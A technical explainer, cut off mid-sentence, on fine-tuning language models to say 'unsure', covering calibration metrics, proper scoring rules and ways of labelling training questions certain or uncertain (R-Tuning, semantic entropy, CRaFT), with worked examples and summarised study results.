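# Fine-tuning language models to say "unsure": training answers and confidence separately

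## What a model learns when it is taught to say "unsure"

A large language model answers a question by generating text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Developers can train the model further to signal when an answer may be wrong. It may decline some questions, or attach a phrase such as "I am unsure" or a confidence figure such as 70% to its answers. Users can then decide what to check, and software can pass doubtful questions to a stronger model or a person.

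Teaching a model to say "unsure" involves answer learning, which changes which answer it gives, and confidence learning, which changes how sure it says it is. Joint training applies one loss or reward to the answer and the confidence statement together. Separated training uses different examples, tokens, stages, rewards or parameters for each. The choice matters because training a model to be more cautious can also change its answers, and training it to answer better can make its stated confidence less accurate.

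### Fine-tuning and the next-token loss

A model first goes through pretraining on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developer wants, such as questions paired with good answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same measure of error as pretraining, the next-token loss, also known as cross-entropy. For a training text made of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ it is

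$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum; a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that $L$ falls. In practice this raises the probability of whatever the training text contains. Developers often leave the question out of the sum, a step known as loss masking, because the model has no need to learn to write questions. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, a method that trains models to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to an answer, counted the loss only on the answer and on the statement of certainty.

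This formula is the same whether or not the model could already answer the question before fine-tuning. Suppose the training set asks in what year a minor composer died and gives the answer 1787, a fact that the model did not learn in pretraining. The loss falls if the model raises the probability of 1787. Over thousands of such examples, it also falls if the model learns to answer questions about years with a year. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so raising the probability of some year leaves less for "I don't know", which is never the target. Zhang and colleagues concluded that training on correct answers alone teaches a model to guess. The correct answers are not harmful in themselves, but the data also need examples in which the right continuation is "I don't know". These examples have to be chosen for the particular model, because a question that one model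 cannot answer may be easy for another.

### Three kinds of output

A model can express doubt by declining to answer (abstaining). It can also answer and add "I am unsure", which gives the user both the answer and a two-level rating of its reliability. Or it can answer and add a numerical confidence score, which gives a finer rating and lets each user choose how much risk to accept.

A developer can easily turn a number into either of the other outputs by picking a cut-off, below which the program prints "I am unsure" or withholds the answer. The reverse isn't possible, because a bare "I don't know" contains no answer to grade. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares three ways of getting a number from a model: a written percentage, a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and the probability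 the model gives to the word "true" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The experimenter reads that last number from the model's token probabilities, since it never appears in the text.

Refusals are hard to score alongside answers that come with a numerical confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, a test of four-option questions, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. They reasoned that leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of the models that refuse most often on hard questions.

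### Ten questions, scored every way

Suppose a model answers six of ten questions correctly. It states 90% confidence on five questions and gets four of them right. It states 40% confidence on the other five and gets two right. We'll call this the 90/40 model.

The answer rate is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining, here 100%. If the developer then makes the model abstain whenever its confidence is below 50%, the answer rate drops to 50%. Accuracy on answered questions, the share of those answers that are right, rises from 60% to 80%. However, two of the five withheld answers were right, which is over-abstention. Neither figure means much without the other, since a model that answers only one question in ten and gets it right has 100% accuracy on answered questions.

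Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Two of the five answers at 40% are right, so they are perfectly calibrated. The answers at 90% are right 80% of the time, so their confidence is ten points too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Half of the answers here have a gap of 0.10 and half have none, so the ECE is 0.05. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that the result can change with the number of groups. ECE also doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence shows the direction, and here 65% minus 60% gives five points of overconfidence.

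AUROC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as one half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and has lower confidence in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a ranking no better than chance scores 0.5.

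The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 40%, it is 0.36 for a right answer and 0.16 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.05, so the Brier score is 0.205.

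Two more models, with the same right and wrong answers, show how far these measures can part company.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/40 | 90% on five answers (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.205 |
| 60% every time | 60% on all ten answers (six right) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 100/90 | 100% on five answers (four right), 90% on five (two right) | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.345 |

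The model that states 60% every time is perfectly calibrated because it is right 60% of the time. But it gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence, so any cut-off makes it answer all ten questions or none. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the same problem in weather forecasting. A forecast that repeats the historical average for the date is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities do not concentrate on what will happen that day. The 60% model has a better ECE than the 90/40 model but a worse Brier score. A low ECE by itself is therefore weak evidence that confidence learning has worked.

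A trained model can end up stating nearly full confidence in every answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and rewarded it only for correct answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, it got 63.0% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. At that accuracy, a model that stated 100% confidence on every question would get the same three scores, with an ECE and Brier score of 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

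The 100/90 pattern, in which confidence is far too high but still informative, also has a real counterpart. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state that chance for each. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, the average forecast was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, but the AUROC was 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Nine successes is a small number, and a forecast about a proof not yet attempted differs from confidence in an answer already given. Still, a mathematician could have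 used these forecasts to decide what to try first, though not to predict how many attempts would succeed.

### Why squared error works and absolute error does not

A developer who wants to train confidence needs a loss that is lowest when the stated number is the true one. Let $p$ be the true chance that an answer is right and $q$ the confidence that the model states. The expected Brier loss and the expected absolute error are

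$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)q$$

In the top line only $(q-p)^2$ depends on $q$, and it vanishes at $q = p$, so the expected Brier loss is lowest when stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The bottom line is a straight line in $q$, so its lowest point is at an end. The best report is 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 if $p$ is below one half, and at exactly one half all reports do equally well. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected Brier loss of 0.24 and stating 100% gives 0.40. Under absolute error, the expected loss is 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so training would push the model towards false certainty.

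A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery list the Brier score as strictly proper, while Brehmer and Gneiting (2019), in *Properization*, use absolute error as an example of an improper rule. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, note that a recent reward for language models, based on the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, is also improper.

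The next-token loss is also a strictly proper scoring rule, since it is the logarithmic score applied to tokens. If 30% of the training questions of a recognisable kind are labelled "I am unsure", the loss is lowest when the model gives that phrase a 30% probability on such questions. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can therefore produce a calibrated statement of doubt, but that doubt is calibrated to the frequency of the label. If the labels are wrong about what the model can answer, the learned doubt will be wrong in the same way.

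The algebra also assumes that the answer is fixed and only the confidence varies. If the same loss can change the answer too, $p$ can change, and the remaining term $p(1-p)$ is zero at both $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, and an answer that is certain to be right, stated with 100% confidence, then both have a Brier loss of zero. Anyone who trains answers and confidence together therefore has to add something that favours the right answer.

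### How well calibrated current models are

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven widely used models. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance, and listed their departures from it. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and two sizes of Llama 3.1, which the researchers ran themselves.

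The questions came from six sets. Four were tests with fixed options: true-or-false trivia, science trivia, logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT), and reading comprehension from the SAT, a college entrance test. In the fifth, the model rated ready-made answers, about half of them false. The sixth, LifeEval, was new. Given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, the model guesses the age at death and estimates how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the real probability, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without otherwise changing the task.

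Across all sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect. On the hardest LifeEval questions, with a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the real chance of success was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a margin of twenty years, confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose on the easier questions, but by less than the chance of success. The hard-easy effect also appeared across subjects. GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on the logic puzzles and got 36% right, then stated 79% on the reading questions and got 93% right. The average gap of nine points therefore depends heavily on which questions are included, and a harder selection would have produced a larger one.

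Reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Part of that lead may come from memory, since an automated check found strong signs in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that the models had drawn on the life tables themselves. Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the replies without such signs. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. The study therefore measures numerical confidence but not abstention.

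Those models date from 2024 and 2025. Overconfidence is still common in later models, but some are well calibrated on some tasks. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103, and Opus 4.6 was underconfident in every category. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. In the question-answering audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. On the narrow task in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five out of six models was either unrelated to whether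 their answers were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong.

Part of the problem arises after pretraining. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six openly available models before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but ECE, calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens, rose by 13.1 points, so the models' confidence matched their accuracy less well. The comparison cannot show which part of instruction tuning caused this, but it gives developers a reason to treat confidence as a separate learning problem.

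They can separate it from answer learning in five ways, singly or in combination:

- With separate examples, some training questions teach the model what to answer and others teach it when to express doubt.
- With separate tokens, the answer and the confidence statement stand in the same text but each has its own loss, as in *ConfTuner* (2025), which applies a Brier loss to the model's probabilities for the confidence values from 0 to 100.
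- With separate stages, the model learns to answer first, and confidence learning begins only afterwards, which is post-hoc calibration.
- With separate rewards, reinforcement learning credits the answer for being correct and the confidence statement for matching the outcome, and keeps the two credits apart.
- With separate parameters, an added component or a second model produces the confidence, like the classifiers that Damani and colleagues trained as a comparison for their own joint method.

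## How training questions are labelled certain or uncertain

Every method of training confidence separately from answers needs examples of when the model should express doubt. Developers usually make these examples by running the model on training questions and labelling each question certain or uncertain. Errors in these labels carry over to the model's stated confidence.

Some datasets already label questions that nobody can answer, such as those with a false premise. These datasets don't cover the ordinary questions that a particular model gets wrong, and they contain errors. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that 17.2% of the examples in one such dataset and 11.1% in another looked suspicious when checked. The first dataset labels some open-ended discussion questions "unknown", although a sensible model should discuss them.

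Labels made for a particular model usually come from one of five sources:

| Source of the label | Answers generated | Answer key needed for the label | Typical wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer checked against the key | 1 per question | Yes | "Certain" for a lucky guess, "uncertain" for a right answer in an unexpected format |
| Success rate | About 10 per question | Yes | Either label, close to the cut-off |
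| Accuracy on a type of question | 1 per question, about 100 questions per type | Yes | "Uncertain" for an easy question of a hard type |
| Disagreement among answers | About 10 per question | No | "Certain" for an error the model always repeats, "uncertain" where several answers are right |
| Average log-probability | 1 per question | No | "Certain" for a wrong answer with high probability, "uncertain" for a right answer with many possible wordings |

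### One answer or ten

In R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues used the check that needs the least compute, in which the model answers each training question once. If the answer matches the key, the question is labelled certain, and otherwise it is labelled uncertain. For open questions, a program looks for the correct answer in the first few tokens of the output, so a right answer after a long preamble counts as wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the program takes the option with the highest probability. A model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, and all those questions are labelled certain. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, attribute much of the noise in such labels to lucky guesses and formatting failures.

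Suppose that a model answers a question correctly in 40% of random samples. It is wrong more often than right, so "uncertain" seems the better label. With a single sample, the question gets a certain label 40% of the time. If the developer instead draws ten samples and requires at least six right answers, the chance of a certain label falls to

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.4^k\, 0.6^{10-k} \approx 0.17.$$

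(A developer who always takes the model's most likely answer gets the same label on every run. But if the right answer happens to be the most likely one, with a probability of only 40%, that label is always "certain".)

Ten samples help less near the cut-off. A question with a success rate of 60% still gets fewer than six right answers 37% of the time. Developers can leave such questions out. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) describes a rule that counts a question as known if at least seven of ten samples are right, unknown if at least seven are wrong, and otherwise leaves it out. Under this rule, the question with a 40% success rate is labelled certain only 5% of the time and uncertain 38% of the time, and it is left out more than half the time. The method requires ten times as much generation as a single sample, and the resulting training set is smaller and leaves out many borderline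 cases.

Whether the noise does harm depends on whether the model is meant to give a yes-or-no decision or a probability. In a large group of similar questions, each with a 40% success rate, single-sample labels mark 40% as certain. The next-token loss is then lowest when the model gives "I am sure" a probability of 40%, the correct figure. With the six-of-ten rule, that probability would settle near 17%. A cut-off therefore produces cleaner labels for a yes-or-no decision but distorts a probability. A developer who wants the model to state a number can use the success rate itself as the target, so that four right answers out of ten become "40%".

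### Averaging over a type of question

Instead of asking a model the same question many times, researchers can measure its average accuracy on similar questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) did this in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, where they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a confidence figure after its answer. They divided arithmetic questions into types by operation, number of digits and number format, and had GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each type. Its accuracy on each type became the label for all 100 answers. If it got 32 right, for example, all 100 answers were labelled "32%", including the 68 wrong ones.

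Lin and colleagues acknowledged that this method may give the correct answer 10 × 10 = 100 a low confidence label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. The method also needs question types that a developer can define in advance, which is easy for computer-generated arithmetic and much harder for general knowledge.

They also trained GPT-3 with a true-or-false label for each individual answer and read its confidence from the probability of the word "True". Both versions were trained on addition and subtraction, then tested on other kinds of question. The type averages gave the better Brier score on questions with several right answers, 0.220 against 0.337. The individual labels did better on multiplication and division, scoring 0.117 against 0.155 for the type averages, which was slightly worse than the 0.153 from stating the same confidence every time. The two versions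 also expressed confidence in different forms, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, something the model learned from the averages carried over to new questions, at least in one of the two tests. Some reinforcement learning methods use a similar group average as the target for stated confidence.

### Disagreement among answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried labels that need no key. In this variant, R-Tuning-U, the model answers each question ten times, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to differ. If $p_j$ is the share of the ten answers that give answer $j$, the entropy

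$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

measures how far they disagree. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, seven of one kind and three of another have 0.61, and ten different answers have 2.30. The half of the training questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure", and the other half get "I am sure". The training text still contains the correct answer in both cases, so the method as a whole does need a key.

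Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They scored the models by average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the share of correct answers at successive cut-offs in that ranking. Higher scores are better, and each cell gives R-Tuning first and R-Tuning-U second.

| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
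|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects as in training | 93.2 / 93.3 | 93.6 / 94.4 | 94.4 / 95.4 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 69.4 / 72.0 | 74.6 / 76.4 | 77.3 / 80.9 |
| MMLU, same subjects as in training | 25.0 / 24.6 | 59.1 / 64.7 | 68.9 / 66.0 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 24.8 / 25.5 | 68.7 / 67.7 | 77.4 / 72.7 |

R-Tuning-U scores higher in all six comparisons on ParaRel but in only two of six on MMLU. Average precision also rises when a model answers more questions correctly, so the differences may not come from better confidence. The table does show that a developer can label the training questions without the answer key and lose little, at least on questions like those in ParaRel.

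R-Tuning-U labels half of the training questions certain regardless of how many the model can answer, which is a weakness. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B got only 26.8% of the MMLU questions on familiar subjects right, barely better than guessing. If the training questions were equally hard, R-Tuning-U labelled at least 23 in every 100 as certain even though the model would have answered them wrongly. The share of certain labels also affects how cautious the model becomes. An and colleagues kept a training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share whose target was an answer rather than "I don't know". As that share rose, the trained models gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

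Entropy over exact wordings also wrongly counts "Paris" and "the city of Paris" as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping answers with the same meaning. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024), models trained on semantic-entropy labels usually did as well as or better than models trained on R-Tuning or R-Tuning-U labels. The R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U models often did worse than the original model. Semantic entropy is still high when a question has several right answers, as with "Name any prime number below 208".

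Disagreement can also supply graded labels. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) sorted questions into five levels by the semantic uncertainty of ten answers, then trained Qwen3-8B on sentences that hedge to the matching degree. They used only 200 questions from SimpleQA, with 40 sentences for each. The AUROC of the model's hedging rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on the harder SimpleQA, where the ECE stayed at about 0.76.

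### Errors that the model repeats

No measure of disagreement can detect an error the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. A question that produces such an error has an entropy of zero, so R-Tuning-U would label it certain.

A success rate gives the right label here, but it does not distinguish between two kinds of failure. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) note that a success rate of zero can mean ten identical wrong answers, which they regard as a firm false belief, or ten different ones, which they regard as guessing. They argue that the two cases should have different confidence targets, so they add to the success rate a correction based on the entropy of the wrong answers. With their settings, the target is 0.25 for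 ten identical wrong answers and 0 for ten different ones. For a question with seven right answers out of ten, it is 0.70 if the three wrong answers agree and about 0.74 if they all differ.

If confidence is supposed to be the chance of being right, the corrected target is too high for consistent errors, because an answer that is wrong ten times out of ten should get a confidence close to zero. In practice, though, it worked better. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B by reinforcement learning with three targets and tested it on two question sets similar to the training data. The ECE was 0.075 with the corrected target, 0.102 with the plain success rate and 0.115 with semantic entropy. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.078, 0.148 and 0.154. On four other question sets, the corrected target had a lower ECE than the success rate in seven out of eight comparisons, though in three of these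 the difference was 0.003 or less. It isn't clear from the results why the corrected target should improve calibration. Possibly, a success rate from ten samples is only a rough estimate, and the pattern of wrong answers adds information about the true rate.

### Labels from token probabilities

A single answer already comes with a measure of doubt, because the model gives a probability to every token it writes. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used the average log-probability of the $m$ tokens in the answer to question $q$:

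$$s(q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores −0.16, and one with 0.5 and 0.3 scores −0.95. The researchers calculated the scores once, from the frozen model (the model before any fine-tuning). Then they changed the target for the lowest-scoring questions to "I'm not sure" and kept the model's own answer as the target for the rest. They did not use an answer key to score or label the questions.

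The researchers tested six models with one to eight billion parameters on 700 short factual questions that shared no people, places or other entities with the training questions. For comparison, they also trained the same models using correctness labels, which came from checking one answer per question against the answer key. They then set the cut-off for $s(q)$ so that both versions answered roughly the same share of questions. A separate model judged the answers.

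| Model | Wrong answers, untrained | Wrong answers, correctness labels | Wrong answers, log-probability labels | Answer rate, log-probability labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
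| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

The percentages of wrong answers exclude unanswered questions. For each model, the 95% confidence intervals of the two trained versions overlapped. Asaria and colleagues conclude that they detected no difference, but they do not claim that the methods are equivalent. At an answer rate of 8%, 700 questions yield only 56 answers to compare, so they could have missed a sizeable difference. They also trained each version only once, so the intervals do not include variation between training runs.

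To test whether extra practice on hard questions could explain the gain, a control model was trained with more weight on the low-scoring questions in the loss, but without changing their answers to "I'm not sure". It still answered nearly every question and made as many errors as the untrained model, so the extra practice did not help. However, this test covered only 250 questions and graded answers with a simple text match instead of the judge. It also doesn't measure how well the abstentions were chosen, because any model that declines its harder questions will make fewer errors on the rest. In the frozen models, $s(q)$ separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86, which is better evidence that the abstentions were well chosen.

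That AUROC may not carry over to other settings. Li and colleagues compared eight confidence signals on Llama-3-8B, including average token probability. Only the success rate and their corrected version of it, both of which use the answer key, scored above 0.65. A developer should measure the AUROC on a few hundred questions with known answers before relying on log-probabilities. Lin and colleagues point out that log-probabilities can mislead because a claim with many possible wordings may have a low probability in each, even if the model is sure of the claim.

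Confident errors are the main weakness, as they are for disagreement. Asaria and colleagues report that on 36% of all test questions, the model answered wrongly with a score too high to trigger abstention. This figure must come from a much looser cut-off than the table's, where wrong answers make up at most about 7% of all questions. The training target on such questions is the model's own answer, so the procedure also trains the model to repeat its confident errors.

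Training with log-probability labels reduced Llama-3.1-8B's errors but also lost about four in ten of its right answers. Before training, the model was right on about 55% of the questions, assuming it answered nearly all of them. After training, it answered 38% and was right on 84% of those, or 32% of the total. Training with correctness labels led to similarly low answer rates, so the log-probability labels were not the cause.

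### Similar questions with opposite labels

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces over-abstention to two conflicts in the labels, one of which is called static conflict. Suppose a model knows which city O'Hare airport serves but gets a nearly identical question about Rockford airport wrong. Labelling by correctness then makes the city the target for the O'Hare question and "I don't know" the target for the Rockford question. The two questions have almost the same representation (the list of numbers that the network computes from the text). Training therefore teaches the model to respond to nearly the same representation in two different ways, and the model may start to decline the O'Hare question too.

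Zhu and colleagues counted how many questions with "I don't know" as their target answer had a close neighbour with an ordinary answer as its target. They found many such pairs, but far fewer when they chose questions by certainty as well as correctness. They measured certainty by how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one option or, for open questions, by how similar its ten answers were.

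An and colleagues filtered out ambiguous questions with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's representation of a question whether the model will answer it correctly. Near the probe's dividing line, its AUROC fell below 0.6, close to chance, so they kept only the quarter of the questions furthest from the line and used the probe's predictions as labels. Their score, from 0 to 100, combines correct answers to questions the model could answer before fine-tuning with abstentions on those it could not. For Qwen3-8B on the trivia set TriviaQA, the score was 75.0 when labels came from a single answer per question with no filter, 76.2 when they kept only questions the model got right or wrong all ten times, and 77.6 with the probe. On NQ, the corresponding scores were 58.7, 60.0 and 61.6.

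Removing ambiguous questions improved the scores only slightly in this test. The evidence that the probe beats repeated sampling is also weaker than An and colleagues suggest. A second version of their probe, which reads the representation after the answer instead of before it, scored 75.6 and 60.0, no better than the ten-answer filter. Removing too many questions can also lower the score. When they kept only the furthest 6% of the questions, the TriviaQA score fell to 68.1, which they attributed to a lack of training data.

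### Stale labels

All these labels describe the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes what it can answer. On ParaRel questions about familiar subjects, LLaMA-7B was right 37.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 63.7% after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, without statements of doubt. Out of every 100 questions, the original model got about 62 wrong, and fine-tuning must have corrected at least 26 of those. If the same holds for the training questions, at least about 42% of the "uncertain" labels were on questions that the fine-tuned model would get right. R-Tuning nevertheless teaches the model to say "I am unsure" on those questions.

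Part of the improvement probably comes from format, because LLaMA-7B was a pretrained model with no practice at giving short answers, and the check covered only the first few tokens. The improvement can also be much smaller. On MMLU questions about familiar subjects, the same model improved from 26.8% to 33.3%, and OpenLLaMA-3B did not improve.

Zhu and colleagues call this second source of over-abstention dynamic conflict, because the model changes during training while its labels stay fixed. Their method, CRaFT, deals with both conflicts before the real fine-tuning begins:

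1. Measure the model's correctness and certainty on every training question. For multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability of the right option. For open questions, it is the success rate over ten samples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers almost perfectly. This rehearsal training is meant to show how fine-tuning shifts the model's abilities without teaching it new facts.
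3. Measure correctness again with the copy. Questions above a cut-off in the original model are candidates for ordinary answers. Questions below it are candidates for "I don't know" only if their correctness fell during rehearsal. If it rose or stayed the same, the question is left out as likely to go stale.
4. From the answer candidates keep those with the highest certainty, and from the "I don't know" candidates those with the lowest. Then fine-tune the original model on these questions.

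The last selection also removes errors that the model makes with high certainty, so CRaFT gives the model no practice in declining them.

In rehearsal with LLaMA3-8B, correctness rose on 69% of the MMLU questions that had started below 0.5. The longer version of the paper, *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), gives the matching count for TriviaQA as 5,034 out of 42,457, or 12%. The MMLU figure includes questions on which the probability of the right option rose only slightly, so it doesn't mean that 69% of the labels became wrong. Some of the TriviaQA increases are due to chance, since a question with a constant success rate of 30% would show more right answers in a second set of ten samples about 40% of the time.

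Zhu and colleagues judged the results by a score that subtracts a penalty for wrong answers from the percentage of right ones:

$$\text{score} = R - W \cdot \frac{R_0}{W_0},$$

where $R$ and $W$ are the percentages of all questions that the trained model answers rightly and wrongly, and $R_0$ and $W_0$ are the same for the original model. LLaMA3-8B started on MMLU with 66.8% right and 33.1% wrong, so each wrong answer there costs as much as two right ones. The right and wrong percentages below leave a remainder, which is the share of abstentions.

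| Model and questions | Right / wrong, correctness labels | Right / wrong, CRaFT | Score, correctness labels | Score, stale-label filter only | Score, certainty filter only | Score, CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 27.2 | 34.0 |
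| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 12.8 | 21.5 |

CRaFT scores better than correctness labels in all four rows, but it also gives fewer right answers in all four, although its stated purpose was to reduce over-abstention. Its largest gain was for LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, where it removed 12.0 points of wrong answers and lost 10.6 points of right ones. That is a clear improvement if wrong answers are weighted twice as heavily as right ones, but a very small one if they are weighted equally. CRaFT made the models abstain more, and on better-chosen questions, but it didn't recover the right answers lost by training with correctness labels.

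The filter for stale labels added 0.2 to 4.6 points by itself. That is less than one might expect from the ParaRel figures, perhaps because both LLaMA models in this experiment were chat models that could already answer in the required format. Stale labels should matter most when developers start from a pretrained model or when the fine-tuning data teach the model a lot.

Labelling questions by what the model knew before fine-tuning also causes problems in evaluation. An and colleagues and *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) both count a test question as known if the model answered it correctly before fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues object that a model that learned the answer during fine-tuning should not get credit for abstaining.

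Developers can also keep the labels up to date as the model changes. *KARL* (2026) uses the samples the model produces during reinforcement learning to estimate what it can answer, so the estimate changes as the model does. In supervised fine-tuning, a simpler option is to finish training the model on answers first, then use it to label the questions.

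## Adding "I am unsure" to an answer or putting it in the answer's place

When a training question is labeled uncertain, its training text can keep the correct answer and add a statement of doubt, or it can contain only the statement of doubt. Zhang and colleagues tried the first option in R-Tuning and the second in a variant called R-Tuning-R.

Suppose a training question asks where Blaine Willenborg was born. The correct answer is Miami, but the model said New York, so the question is labelled uncertain. The methods then teach the model to write the following:

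| Method | In the answer's place | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Miami | Nothing |
| R-Tuning | Miami | I am unsure |
| R-Tuning-R | It is not known | Nothing |

R-Tuning puts a fixed question between the answer and the statement of doubt: "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" At test time, a program adds this question and the words "I am" after the model's answer, and the model generates "sure" or "unsure". R-Tuning-R takes its statements of doubt from a list of 16, such as "It is impossible to know". For questions classed as certain, R-Tuning adds "I am sure", while R-Tuning-R keeps the answer as it is.

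Let $q$ be an uncertain question, $a$ its correct answer and $u$ the statement of doubt. Leaving aside the averaging over tokens, the losses for R-Tuning and R-Tuning-R are

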